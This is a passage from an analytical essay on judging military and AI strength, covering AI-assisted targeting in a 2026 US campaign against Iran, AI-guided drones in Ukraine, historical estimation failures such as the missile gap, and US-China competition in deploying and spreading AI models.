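| Islamic State, from 2014 | Just over 3,000 targets in six months | A scattered enemy with few fixed sites |
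| Gaza, 2023 | 11,000 targets in 23 days, about 478 a day | Next to Israel, which also used AI |
| Lebanon, September 2024 | 1,600 targets on the first day | Next to Israel, which already used AI for targeting |

The first day of the 2026 campaign in Iran looks almost seven times as intense when compared with 1991 and about twice as intense when compared with 2003. Guided weapons improved a good deal between 2003 and 2026. Israel struck more targets on its first day in Lebanon than the Americans did in Iran. Isolating AI's part would require knowing what the same American force would have done in 2026 without Maven, and none of these campaigns shows that.

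The Pentagon could get closer to an answer from its own records. It could compare the time from detecting a target to striking it in headquarters that received Maven at different dates, and check how many targets each staff officer prepared. It would also need to record how many proposed targets human reviewers rejected. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House warns, in Klare's account, that review could become "a mere formality" if people trust the machine too readily. Output would then rise because officers had stopped checking, and the higher target count would look like progress even though review had become less careful.

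Such counts reveal little about whether a target was right. On the first day, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that American intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a military base. He also writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list, but he calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. RUSI's analysts also blame faulty historical data, though they infer from how Maven works that AI tools were almost certainly involved in some part of the planning. The published findings establish that the data were out of date, but not that AI caused the error.

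### What happened to the war aims

The United States officially aimed to weaken Iran's missile forces, navy, nuclear programme and support for armed groups abroad. *Strategic Attack on Iran*, an early August analysis in the American law and policy journal Just Security, adds that political leaders hinted at regime change. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf states ship much of their oil, reopening it became another aim.

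The bombing achieved part of this. American forces gained almost complete control of the air and destroyed much of Iran's military equipment, and the opening strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. But his son Mojtaba, who is thought to be at least as hardline, succeeded him. In August nobody outside Iran could verify where much of its enriched uranium was. The strait, which had been open when the war began, was nearly empty. The National's *US says Iran refusing concessions in back channel talks* (2026) cites shipping data showing that five commodity vessels passed through on one Saturday in mid-August and none the next day, compared with more than 130 ships a day before the war. Some crews had probably switched off their transponders, and the pre-war figure may cover more kinds of ship, but neither could explain such a large fall.

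Diplomacy hadn't secured the remaining aims either. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that under an interim agreement in June, Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions. The agreement's 60-day deadline passed on 17 August with the two sides further apart than when they signed, according to Arab News' *With 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal expiring, things remain deadlocked* (2026). Naharnet's *Trump, Vance signal progress in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* (2026) reports that Iran offered in early November to reopen the strait under strict conditions. But a senior Iranian official said a deal was still far off, according to *Iran, US still far apart on deal* (Hafezi and Choukeir, 2026).

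On 8 November Trump called new strikes on Iran "highly unlikely" if the talks progressed, while both countries reported attacks on ships in or near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Reuters' *Trump says he is highly unlikely to order Iran strikes* (2026). Qatar was still mediating on 6 December, and the fight over the strait still dominated the negotiations, according to Carrión's *Catar, un mediador bajo el fuego cruzado* (2026).

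Just Security explains how so many successful strikes could fail to reopen a strait. A believable threat is enough to keep shipowners away, so Iran can stop shipping without a large force. Suppose that owners refuse to sail if the chance of being hit is above one in 1,000, and that Iran's forces start with enough weapons to make it one in 50. Destroying 90% of those weapons might cut the risk to one in 500. The air force could fairly report a great success, but the risk would still be too high for owners to sail.

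To avoid this problem, planners following American air force doctrine should start from the objective, work out what effect would achieve it, and only then choose targets and weapons. Just Security argues that the campaign instead drifted towards destroying Iranian equipment for its own sake. The opening strikes threw Iran's command into disorder, but the United States had no follow-on operation ready to exploit it. This was a failure of force employment in a broad sense, and faster targeting couldn't make up for it.

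Faster targeting can create a new problem by using up weapons sooner. Boot reports that the US Army fired its entire stock of the new Precision Strike Missile, and that replacing the best munitions will take years. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) also describes the war as draining American military stocks.

None of this shows that Maven failed, since a targeting system can work very well in a war with badly chosen aims. The war is good evidence that American forces can strike a very large number of targets, and modest evidence that AI helped them do it. It is poor evidence that AI makes the United States more likely to achieve its aims in a war, particularly against a country that can shoot back at American aircraft.

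### Hit rates in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine should provide clearer evidence, because each attack is a separate event that either hits or misses, and because AI is used for a well-defined task. A pilot usually steers an attack drone by radio, and jamming can cut the link just before the drone arrives. With AI guidance, the pilot picks the target while the link still works, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself.

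Polyakova reports that AI raised drones' success rate under jamming from as low as 20% to as high as 80%. At those rates, a unit would need an average of five drones per hit without AI and 1.25 with it. Even if the AI version cost 50% more, each hit would cost less than 40% as much as before.

But "as low as" and "as high as" describe extremes. If success rates range from 20% to 50% without AI and from 50% to 80% with it, the midpoints are 35% and 65%, so the typical rate slightly less than doubles instead of quadrupling. The gain should also be smaller where jamming is light, because a pilot who keeps the link can hit the target without help.

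Russia claims a hit rate of 77.7% for the Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Ruzic (2026) repeats the claim in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article in a US Army War College journal, citing the defence news site Army Recognition. He also cites public trackers that had recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. Russia has an interest in reporting a high figure, and Ruzic notes that military secrecy makes the failure rate hard to verify.

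The 77.7% hit rate could be accurate for recorded attacks and still overstate how effective Lancets are. At that rate, 2,800 recorded attacks would include about 2,176 hits. If Russia launched another 1,200 Lancets that crashed, got lost or were shot down by Ukrainian forces before anyone recorded an attack, the hit rate per launch would be 54%. A hit may also only damage its target or strike a decoy.

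More importantly for claims about AI, this is the weapon's hit rate, and AI may have contributed little to it. Some Lancets carry Nvidia computing modules for automatic targeting, but people and other drones also help find the targets. In a January 2026 attack that Ruzic describes, reconnaissance drones sent the coordinates of a Ukrainian anti-aircraft gun before the Lancet struck it. The claimed rate doesn't separate attacks that relied on AI from those a person could have guided just as well.

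The claim that Lancets are good value is more secure than their reported hit rate, because it would hold even if Russia had exaggerated that rate a good deal. At $35,000 each, 4,000 Lancets would cost $140 million, or about $64,000 for each of 2,176 hits. If only one hit in four destroyed its target, each destroyed target would cost about $257,000, still far less than the several million dollars many of the targets are worth.

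A fair test of AI guidance would use identical drones and switch the guidance on or off at random before each launch. The same pilots would fly them against similar targets under similar jamming. The testers would count every launch, including drones that never arrived, and would record destroyed targets separately from hits. Without random assignment, commanders may save their AI drones for the most heavily jammed areas, which would make the guidance look less effective than it is, or give them to their best pilots, which would make it look more effective.

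Armies at war may be unwilling to run such a trial, but even a record of all launches would be more useful than the figures now available. Ruzic reports that Bumblebee drones, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt funded and which can make the final attack on their own, had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. A Russian technical report praised the drone's components and expected it to be effective, and Russia has little reason to exaggerate the quality of an enemy weapon. This evidence shows that the drones were in regular use and that Russia took them seriously, but not how often they hit their targets.

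Ruzic's main argument is about organisations. In Ukraine, software developers work close to the units that use their drones and send them updates during the fighting, and the government's Brave1 programme moves new technology into combat within weeks. Ruzic says American defence programmes typically take five to ten years. This contrast fits Horowitz's theory, since the United States has far more money than Ukraine but finds it harder to change its routines. Ruzic doubts that a country at peace could copy the whole Ukrainian system, because people accept its risks only while their survival is at stake. His claim that Russia's methods have proved superior to Western ones is less convincing because it relies partly on the Lancet's unverified record.

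Evidence about China is even thinner. Ruzic believes China is combining Western technology with Russian speed, but he infers this from published doctrine, industrial policy and exercises. In one of these exercises, in March 2026, a group of unmanned boats patrolled and intercepted vessels off Zhuhai. An exercise like this can show that the boats work together when their operators know roughly what to expect. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has no combat record to compare with the American campaign in Iran or with either side's drones in Ukraine.

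## Military estimates misled by counts of weapons and spending

When a country hasn't fought a major war for decades, its rivals judge its armed forces mainly by what it owns and spends. Andrew Marshall, then at RAND, called this an "evasion of the problem" in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966). He complained that most comparisons were tables of men and weapons, which leave out what one country's forces could do against another's.

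A table of forces leaves out distance. Marshall described an attempt to map how far from home the United States and China could each keep a given number of units supplied. The line where the two were equal ran far inside Asia, even in difficult terrain such as India's northern borders, contrary to what most people assumed. A count of Chinese divisions would have included many that China couldn't have supplied there.

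Marshall also doubted that anyone could rank countries by military power. Suppose that country A has submarines, B is an island with a strong air force, and C has a large army and a land border with A. A might starve B by sinking its merchant ships, B might destroy C's army from the air, and C might overrun A. Each would be stronger than one of the others and weaker than the other, so no total of men and weapons could rank them.

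Even the more careful calculations tended to assume that both sides would use their forces equally well, which Marshall thought was rare in real wars. Military planners often skipped the calculation and copied their opponents. If the other side bought bombers, they bought bombers too, even though better air defences might have protected them more.

### Tanks in 1940

Marshall used Germany's defeat of France and Britain in 1940 to show how counts can mislead. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser counts 2,439 German tanks against 4,204 Allied tanks, 3,254 of them French. About 60% of the German tanks were light models, and the lightest carried only machine guns. Many French tanks had thicker armour and bigger guns.

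A common rule of thumb held that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. When Germany attacked France in 1940, it had fewer than three tanks for every five on the Allied side, so a long stalemate would have been a reasonable forecast. According to Biddle's *Military Power*, Allied leaders expected something close to the trench warfare of 1914–18, and most German planners also expected a long war. But France asked for an armistice 38 days after the attack began.

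The tank count left out where the tanks were and how their crews used them. Germany put seven of its ten armoured divisions into the advance through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, where the French defences were weak. The best Allied mobile forces had moved north into Belgium. France had spread many of its tanks among infantry units, and many had no radio, so commanders couldn't easily gather them for a counterattack. With 1,500 tanks against 300 in one sector, for example, the Germans would have outnumbered the Allies five to one there, despite having fewer tanks overall.

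France's defeat in 1940 is an imperfect example of a misleading count. French intelligence greatly overestimated the number of German tanks, so French leaders weren't relying on a favourable count. The German plan was also a gamble. German columns jammed the Ardennes roads for days, and a prompt Allied air attack on them might have changed the result. An accurate count would have been a bad basis for a forecast, but even perfect knowledge of German tactics wouldn't have made the outcome certain.

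### The missile gap

In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, Americans were alarmed by weapons that the Soviet Union hadn't built. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the gap was the difference between the number of intercontinental ballistic missiles that the United States then planned to have and the number that analysts thought the Soviet Union would have. Comparisons of AI investment have the same weakness when they set one country's announced plans beside an outsider's forecast for the other.

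The largest forecast came in December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) and the later estimates show how the numbers changed.

| Date of estimate | Date it describes | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | Possibly 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
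| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 launchers |
| Late 1963 | October 1963 | 105–120 launchers |

The February 1960 forecast of Soviet ICBM strength was six to 20 times as high as the September 1961 estimate, and the CIA later decided that even the 1961 estimate had been somewhat too high. According to a later estimate published by the State Department, the first Soviet ICBM was deployed on only four launchers at one complex.

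American intelligence had good evidence about the missile because it could follow the test flights, but it knew very little about production. In a draft briefing note from February 1961, which the CIA preserved with its history, the senior analyst Sherman Kent called the evidence on production "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that analysts would have preferred not to give numbers, but felt they had to because the threat was so important.

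Analysts had found no firm evidence of Soviet missiles in the field, but they couldn't search most of the country, so they didn't conclude that there were none. They based their estimates on what the Soviet Union could do and would want to do. It had a working missile, it had cut back its long-range bombers, and a large missile force would have given it a great advantage. In *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a former participant recalls that a working group in April 1960 could find only one operational site, while the forecast at the time called for 35 missiles by the middle of the year.

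Consulting more experts didn't solve the problem. The CIA asked 40 outside advisers about Soviet missiles in 1958 and 1959, but they lacked the same evidence the CIA did. The intelligence agencies shared their information and still disagreed. According to a September 1961 memo published by the State Department, their estimates that summer ranged from "a few" to 125. The Air Force, whose bombers and missiles would have to counter the threat, tended to give high numbers, and the Army often gave low ones.

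Earlier analysts were right that the Soviet Union could make an ICBM, but they wrongly treated this as evidence that it would make hundreds. They did not account for a decision by Soviet leaders, who seem to have chosen in about 1958 to build only a few of their first model and wait for a better one. The September 1961 estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) concluded that the first model was powerful and reliable but probably too cumbersome to deploy widely.

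The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from 1960 judged that one of the possible Soviet missile programmes could severely damage most American bomber bases by about the middle of 1961. That might have let the Soviet Union strike first and escape much of the retaliation. The force that analysts found in 1961 couldn't do this, although it was still a grave threat to American cities. Twenty missiles were enough to destroy a few cities but far too few to disarm the United States, so even a correct count had to be judged against a stated purpose.

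The counts became much more useful when analysts had better evidence. By September 1961, they could see launch sites under construction and knew roughly how long a site took to finish, so they could base their forecast on construction already under way. They predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, which fits well with the 105 to 120 that analysts later estimated for that October. The Air Force's intelligence chief had dissented and predicted about 250.

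### The price of the Soviet armed forces

In principle, spending figures let analysts add tanks to submarines, since both have a price. But the CIA couldn't look up Soviet defence spending, because the published budget hid most of it. Kerlin's *Military-Economic Estimating* describes how analysts estimated the total from the weapons instead. They estimated what an American manufacturer would charge to make each Soviet weapon, then converted dollars into roubles with a separate ratio for each broad type of weapon.

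The spending estimate therefore depended on the conversion ratio as well as the number of weapons. If the Soviet Union had 1,000 tanks that would each cost $400,000 to make in America, their dollar value would be $400 million. At 0.5 roubles to the dollar, the estimate would be 200 million roubles. At 0.8, it would be 320 million, which is 60% more for the same tanks.

In May 1976, new information led CIA analysts to raise their estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1975 from 34 billion roubles to between 55 and 60 billion, according to *Watching the Bear*, a history of the agency's Soviet analysis. About 90% of the increase came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs. The CIA said that its view of the size and capabilities of Soviet forces hadn't changed.

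The revision implied that Soviet defence production was less efficient than analysts had believed, although it alarmed Washington and the larger figure was easy to mistake for a larger threat. Senator William Proxmire, whose subcommittee held hearings on the subject, concluded that the Russians were "spending more and enjoying it less". Even if the remaining tenth of the increase came entirely from larger programmes, each rouble had bought over a third less than the old estimate suggested. The estimated share of Soviet output spent on defence rose from under 8% to 11–13%.

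The higher burden did matter for judging the Soviet economy and its leaders' intentions. A country that spends an eighth of its output on defence has less for factories and consumers, which could weaken it over decades. The higher burden could also be a sign of determination, since Soviet leaders were accepting a heavier sacrifice than Americans had realised. Both inferences could hold even if the Soviet army was no stronger in 1976 than analysts had thought in 1975.

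Comparisons in dollars were also flawed because they valued Soviet conscripts at American wages, although the Soviet Union paid them very little. A pay rise for American soldiers could therefore increase the estimated cost of the Soviet army. The Defense Department (1975) reported that Soviet military activity had exceeded America's every year since 1971, and by at least 20% in 1974. But it noted that such comparisons measured the resources going into the two forces, not how efficiently either side used them.

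Analysts knew about this limit but still found it hard to stop relying on a single number. Hildebrandt (1980), in *Military Expenditure, Force Potential, and Relative Military Power*, quoted CIA director Stansfield Turner's warning that cost estimates alone couldn't show the relative effectiveness of the two forces. Hildebrandt then built an index of military strength from costs. He excluded spending on research and on additions to future forces, and added the cost of having money tied up in existing weapons.

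Hildebrandt calculated that American "force potential" fell by about 10% from 1972 to 1977, while the Soviet figure grew at about the same rate as spending, or 4–5% a year. These figures imply that American strength relative to Soviet strength fell by more than a quarter in five years. Hildebrandt warned that his assumptions, including that Soviet equipment lasted as long as American equipment, ruled out any firm conclusion. A larger problem is that the index rises when an army costs more to run, even if the extra money only replaces engines that crews have ruined through bad maintenance.

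The CIA also erred in the other direction, by overestimating how fast Soviet military spending was growing. In the late 1970s and early 1980s it repeatedly reported growth of 4–5% a year. In 1983 it announced that Soviet weapons purchases had been flat since 1976 and that total spending had grown much more slowly than it had thought. According to a CIA history, senior officials at the agency and the Pentagon resisted the new figures, which came as President Reagan's military build-up was accelerating.

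### Russia's modern equipment

In December 2021, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, reported that just over 71% of the armed forces' equipment was modern, an indicator that seemed to measure quality as well as quantity. The government had set a target of 70% for 2020.

A percentage like this can rise without any gain in fighting power. An army with 50 modern tanks and 50 old ones is 50% modern. If it scraps 29 of the old ones and buys nothing, it becomes 70% modern. The percentage also depends on the definition of "modern", which in Russia's case could include Soviet designs with new sights, radios and armour. Some of those upgrades were worthwhile, but a 1980s tank with a better sight counted the same as a new one.

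Western officials had other reasons to expect a quick Russian victory in Ukraine, including the size of the force on the border and Russia's recent experience in Syria. In early February 2022, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American military officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February and had withdrawn from the Kyiv region by early April.

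Russia failed to take Kyiv even though its troops north of the city outnumbered the Ukrainians by 12 to one, according to a November 2022 RUSI study by Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues. The study found that Russia had kept its plan so secret that many units got their orders only hours before they crossed the border and had little time to prepare for a real fight. Michael Kofman and Rob Lee, two specialists on the Russian military, pointed out that Russia kept many units only partly manned in peacetime, and that these units went to war with plenty of armoured vehicles but too few infantry to protect them. Measuring the share of Russia's equipment that was modern couldn't have revealed either problem.

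Russia's stocks still mattered after its failure at Kyiv. The war turned into years of attrition, in which Russia's larger population and thousands of stored vehicles helped it replace heavy losses. Counts were a better guide to how long Russia could keep fighting than to the first six weeks, which they predicted poorly.

Observers also misjudged which Ukrainian weapons mattered. Zabrodskyi and colleagues credit the defence of Kyiv mainly to the massed fire of two artillery brigades, although portable anti-tank missiles became its symbol.

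### Guided bombs in 1991

Guided weapons made up only about 8% of the munitions that American aircraft used in the 1991 Gulf War, though they accounted for about 84% of the cost. Television showed guided bombs flying through the windows of Iraqi buildings, and many viewers gave these new weapons too much credit, concluding that they had won the war almost by themselves.

The popular view could still be right despite the small share. If one guided bomb is as effective as 20 unguided ones, a force in which 8% of the bombs are guided gets more than 60% of its effect from them. The Pentagon similarly reported that F-117s, stealth aircraft that dropped laser-guided bombs, flew 2% of the attack missions but struck about 40% of the strategic targets, such as command centres and power stations. How much guided weapons mattered depended on how often they hit and what they destroyed.

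In a 1997 evaluation, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, compared claims about the F-117 aircraft with wartime records. The Pentagon, the Air Force and the manufacturer had said that 80% of its bombs hit their targets. The GAO put the hit rate at between 41% and 60%. The GAO considered this highly effective, and it was far better than unguided bombs could do. But a planner who believed the 80% figure and sent two bombs at each target would expect to hit 96% of the targets at least once, and would hit only 75% of them if the true rate were 50%.

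The GAO also found that targets analysts judged successfully destroyed had received an average of 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones, so the war hadn't matched the ideal of one bomb for each target. Cloud, smoke and dust had often interfered with the sensors that the guided weapons relied on. Damage records were also incomplete, so the GAO couldn't determine exactly how much each type of weapon had contributed to the damage.

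Forecasts made before the war with Iraq greatly overestimated American losses. They used computer models, historical comparisons and the judgement of experienced officers to predict casualties against Iraq's large and well-equipped army. Biddle reports that the closest estimate was more than twice the actual number, the next best was six times too high, and most were at least ten times too high. Some official projections were more than 200 times too high. Biddle blames the neglect of force employment, which is how an army uses its troops and weapons. People who overrated Iraq before the war and people who overrated guided bombs after it both gave too little weight to the Iraqi army's lack of fighting skill.

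### Testing counts against many wars

Statistical tests give better evidence of whether counts are generally useless, which these cases can't show. Biddle writes that the standard measures of military capability are "no better than coin flips at predicting real military outcomes". The most widely used measure combines military spending, military personnel, energy use, iron and steel production, total population and urban population. The side with fewer material resources has won about half of all modern wars.

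A coin flip is a low standard, but there are too few wars to measure precisely how an indicator compares with it. In a sample of 50 wars, a fair coin would pick at least 31 winners about 6% of the time. An indicator that picked 31 winners, or 62%, might therefore be no better than chance or might be moderately useful.

In a 2010 reply to this argument, the political scientist Michael Beckley objected that wars are a biased sample, because governments avoid wars they are sure to lose. Suppose that in 80 of 100 disputes, one side is so much stronger that the other gives way. The remaining 20 lead to war because the two sides are closely matched in strength and determination, and the side with more resources wins ten. Someone who looks only at the wars will find that resources predict the winner half the time, although they predict the outcome in 90 of the 100 disputes.

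Beckley also objected to Biddle's tests on battles, which compared countries' total resources with casualty ratios. A casualty ratio measures how well soldiers fight, but a large army may fight badly and still win. If 10,000 skilled soldiers kill or wound five enemies for each of their own losses, they will still lose to an army of 60,000 that is willing to fight on. Beckley argued that a fair test should use resources per person to predict quality, and total resources only to predict quantity.

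He ran that test on 381 battles fought since 1900, using data that Biddle and Stephen Long had compiled. He measured the outcome as the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. His main measure of economic development was the attacker's income per person divided by the sum of the two sides' incomes per person, so an attacker with $30,000 per person facing a defender with $10,000 would score 0.75.

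Beckley found that richer sides fought better. The result held when he left out the most unequal pairs of countries, when he used only one battle a month for each pair of opponents, and when he replaced income with energy use or steel production per person. It also held for whole wars in a different dataset. Once he took income into account, levels of schooling and most cultural differences no longer had a clear link with casualties, and democracies did somewhat worse. Military spending per soldier also stopped mattering once he included the other factors. Beckley's explanation was that developed economies make more reliable equipment, maintain it better, and have more skilled people to run complicated organisations.

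His evidence has limits too. Most of the 381 battles come from a few large wars, so they amount to far fewer than 381 independent tests, and leaving out battles in the same month only partly corrects for this. He found an association with casualty ratios across many battles, not a rate of correct predictions. A factor can have a clear average effect and still lead to wrong predictions in many individual cases.

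Beckley's measure, which combines size and economic development, doesn't explain two of the cases above well. France and Germany had broadly similar incomes per person in 1940, so economic development couldn't have predicted such a one-sided result. In 2022, Russia had more people than Ukraine and more than twice the income per person. The measure would therefore have favoured Russia, as the counts of weapons did, but Russia failed to take Kyiv.

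Biddle and Beckley both reject estimates based only on counts of weapons, and both accept that armies differ greatly in how well they use what they have. They differ over whether an analyst has to study an army's methods directly or can estimate its quality from its country's wealth. Wealth is much easier to measure and is a sensible starting point for a long-term comparison of many countries, which is how Beckley used it in a later measure of net resources (2018). A forecast about one campaign also needs direct evidence about training, planning and supply, because these can vary greatly between equally rich countries.

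### The estimates nobody remembers

Historians and officials often cite the missile gap and the fall of France because the errors were so large. Accurate estimates rarely become well known, so famous failures can't show how often counts mislead.

The September 1961 missile estimate is famous for sharply reducing the estimated number of Soviet ICBMs. It also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. According to the State Department text, this was essentially the same number as in the estimate three months earlier, and the new evidence strongly supported it. Analysts had used much the same methods for both kinds of missile, but their earlier estimates were badly wrong for ICBMs and about right for medium-range missiles.

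To find out how often such estimates fail, researchers would have to choose a complete series before looking at the results, such as every numerical forecast in the American intelligence estimates of Soviet forces from 1950 to 1990, and score each forecast against what the Soviet Union actually had. They would also have to record what readers inferred from each number and score that separately, because readers can draw a wrong conclusion from a corrected figure. For example, when the CIA corrected its estimate of Soviet military spending in 1976, readers who took the correction to mean that the Soviet army was stronger were mistaken.

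## From effectiveness to an advantage over a rival

Marshall's view that a country's military strength depends on what its opponent can do also applies to AI in the economy. Suppose AI cuts the cost of building a ship by 10% in both the United States and China. An American ship falls from $100 million to $90 million and a Chinese one from $80 million to $72 million. Both countries gain, but the Chinese ship is still a fifth cheaper. If only American shipyards had the AI, the gap would be smaller, but only until Chinese yards bought or copied it.

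A rival can also counter an effective system. Suppose an army has software that recognises tanks from the air, and 80% of the missiles it guides hit the object it picked. The enemy then puts out four inflatable tanks for every real one. If the software can't tell them apart, 80% of the missiles still hit the object it picked, but only 16% hit a real tank.

### A lead at the frontier and a slow rollout

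A country can have better models than its rival but worse ones in everyday use. Suppose country A's best models are six months ahead of country B's, but A takes 12 months to get a new model into ordinary use in its firms and public services, while B takes four.

People in A are therefore working with a model that A's developers finished 12 months ago. People in B are working with one that B's developers finished four months ago, which is as good as the model A finished ten months ago. Compared with A's frontier, B's deployed models are 10 months behind and A's are 12. B is two months ahead in deployed capability, although its developers are six months behind. In general, B is ahead in deployed capability when

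A's deployment time − B's deployment time > A's lead at the frontier

The example assumes that both countries keep replacing their models at these speeds, use them for the same tasks on the same scale, and use only their own models. It also assumes that a newer model does the work better, which may not be true of simple tasks such as sorting email.

The result depends on the size of the lead. Recent estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from two to nine months. With a two-month gap, B's deployed models would be six months ahead of A's, but with a nine-month gap they would be one month behind.

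Deployment times vary widely even within one company. DoorDash, an American food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it could take up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A national average would combine programmers who change models overnight with hospitals that need months of testing, so a comparison between countries should specify the kind of work it covers.

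### Models that anyone can download

Countries already use models developed in other countries. A developer that releases an open-weight model can't take back the copies people download, and often doesn't know who has them. Two rival countries get the model on the same day, so neither gains an advantage unless it uses the model sooner or better than the other.

Rivals can also copy the capabilities of closed models through distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

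The Republican chairmen of two congressional committees investigated how American companies use Chinese models, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published their report on 20 November. They found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

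DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. Together they could have cost as little as $125,000, so the number could reflect a lot of experimenting rather than heavy reliance. The chairmen also chose the three companies as illustrations, so their experience can't show how common such use is.

### Which country gets the credit

Which country to credit for AI use depends on the question. Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges would count as American in a survey of AI adoption, but as Chinese in a study of whose models people use. CSIS similarly points out that some of what looks like American success in spreading AI depends on Chinese models.

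| Question | Country to credit for Airbnb's use of Qwen |
|---|---|
| Whose firms put AI to work? | United States |
| Whose developers built a model good enough for the job? | China |
| Who gains money directly? | Mainly the United States, because Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for the model |
| Who decides whether to release the next version? | China |

To estimate how much of the American gain depends on China, an analyst would ask what Airbnb would lose without Qwen. If AI saved the company $10 million a year with Qwen and would save $8 million with the best American substitute, Qwen would account for $2 million of the saving. These amounts are invented, but the substitute may well be worse or more expensive for a company that wants to run its own model. In a ranking the chairmen cite, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

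China may benefit in other ways. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption, and it counts over 100,000 models derived from Qwen. Alibaba can study the published ones, but it learns little from a private version on Airbnb's servers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says it is uncertain whether Chinese developers can turn the popularity of their open models into lasting businesses.

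The chairmen worry mainly about dependence. They compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms, and DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models at once.

China has more leverage over future models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. An American company that had built its products around Chinese models could then be left with an ageing version while its Chinese competitors upgraded.

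### Website visits from 135 countries

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND study by Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), compared the worldwide popularity of American and Chinese models. It used the web analytics company Similarweb's estimates of monthly visits from 135 countries to seven American and 13 Chinese AI services. Total monthly visits rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025.

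After DeepSeek released R1, visits to Chinese services jumped from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, and their share of the total rose from 3% to 13%. By August their share had fallen to about 6%, while American services had 93%. The Chinese share grew in every country in the data, but by very different amounts. It rose from 5.1% to 35.3% in Yemen and from 0.4% to 4.4% in the United States.

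Wang and Siler-Evans looked for reasons. Chinese models cost developers a sixth to a quarter as much as American ones, but about 98% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so most people never encounter the price difference. Chinese models had nearly caught up in the number of languages they support. Chinese embassies announced more AI cooperation than American ones did, though the researchers doubt that this affects which chatbot people use. Poorer countries tended to use Chinese models more, but the correlation with income per person was only −0.25, so income accounts for about 6% of the variation.

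Having ruled out other explanations, they think weak performance had probably held Chinese models back until R1. Publicity may also have mattered, since the Chinese share halved within six months, which could happen if many visitors were only curious. Whatever the cause, the American lead in visits shrank from about 94 percentage points to 74 in two months, so it's a poor basis for predicting which country will have more users in five years.

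Website visits leave out phone apps, copies of models that companies run themselves, and software that connects to a model directly. Direct connections brought in about 85% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Wang and Siler-Evans. Omitting apps seems especially serious for China. Six percent of the 8.2 billion visits in August 2025 is about 490 million. China had 602 million generative AI users in the second half of that year, so even if all 490 million visits had come from China, that would be less than one per user that month. Some of those users rarely used AI, but a lot of Chinese use probably took place in apps that the study didn't cover.

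Chinese models have a much larger share by other measures. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) puts it at 30% of global AI "workloads" by the end of 2025. OODA Loop's *China’s AI for All Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* cites a report that they accounted for nearly 60% of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter. These figures give more weight to heavy users, such as software developers, than visit counts do, since a visit to ask one question can count the same as a day's work.

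### Gross and net resources

Counts of users and chips also leave out costs, an objection Beckley made to the usual measures of national power in his 2018 article *The Power of Nations*. He distinguishes a country's gross resources, such as its total output or all its soldiers, from its net resources, which are what remains after it has paid to produce its output, provide for its people and keep order. A poor country with a huge population may have a large economy but little to spare for competing with a rival.

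Historical records don't allow anyone to add up these costs directly for many countries, so Beckley used an approximation:

net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person

Suppose two countries each have a GDP of $5 trillion, but the first has a billion people with $5,000 each and the second has 100 million people with $50,000 each. The second country scores ten times as high on Beckley's measure.

Beckley tested the measure on wars and disputes involving great powers over about 200 years. It predicted the outcomes more accurately than gross measures such as GDP alone or the standard composite of military, industrial and population figures. It also fitted the data better in most of the recent published studies he reran with it. In the 19th century, for example, Britain defeated China more than once, although China had the larger economy, but China was far poorer per person. The results support taking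 account of costs, but they don't prove that multiplying GDP by GDP per person is the best way to do it.

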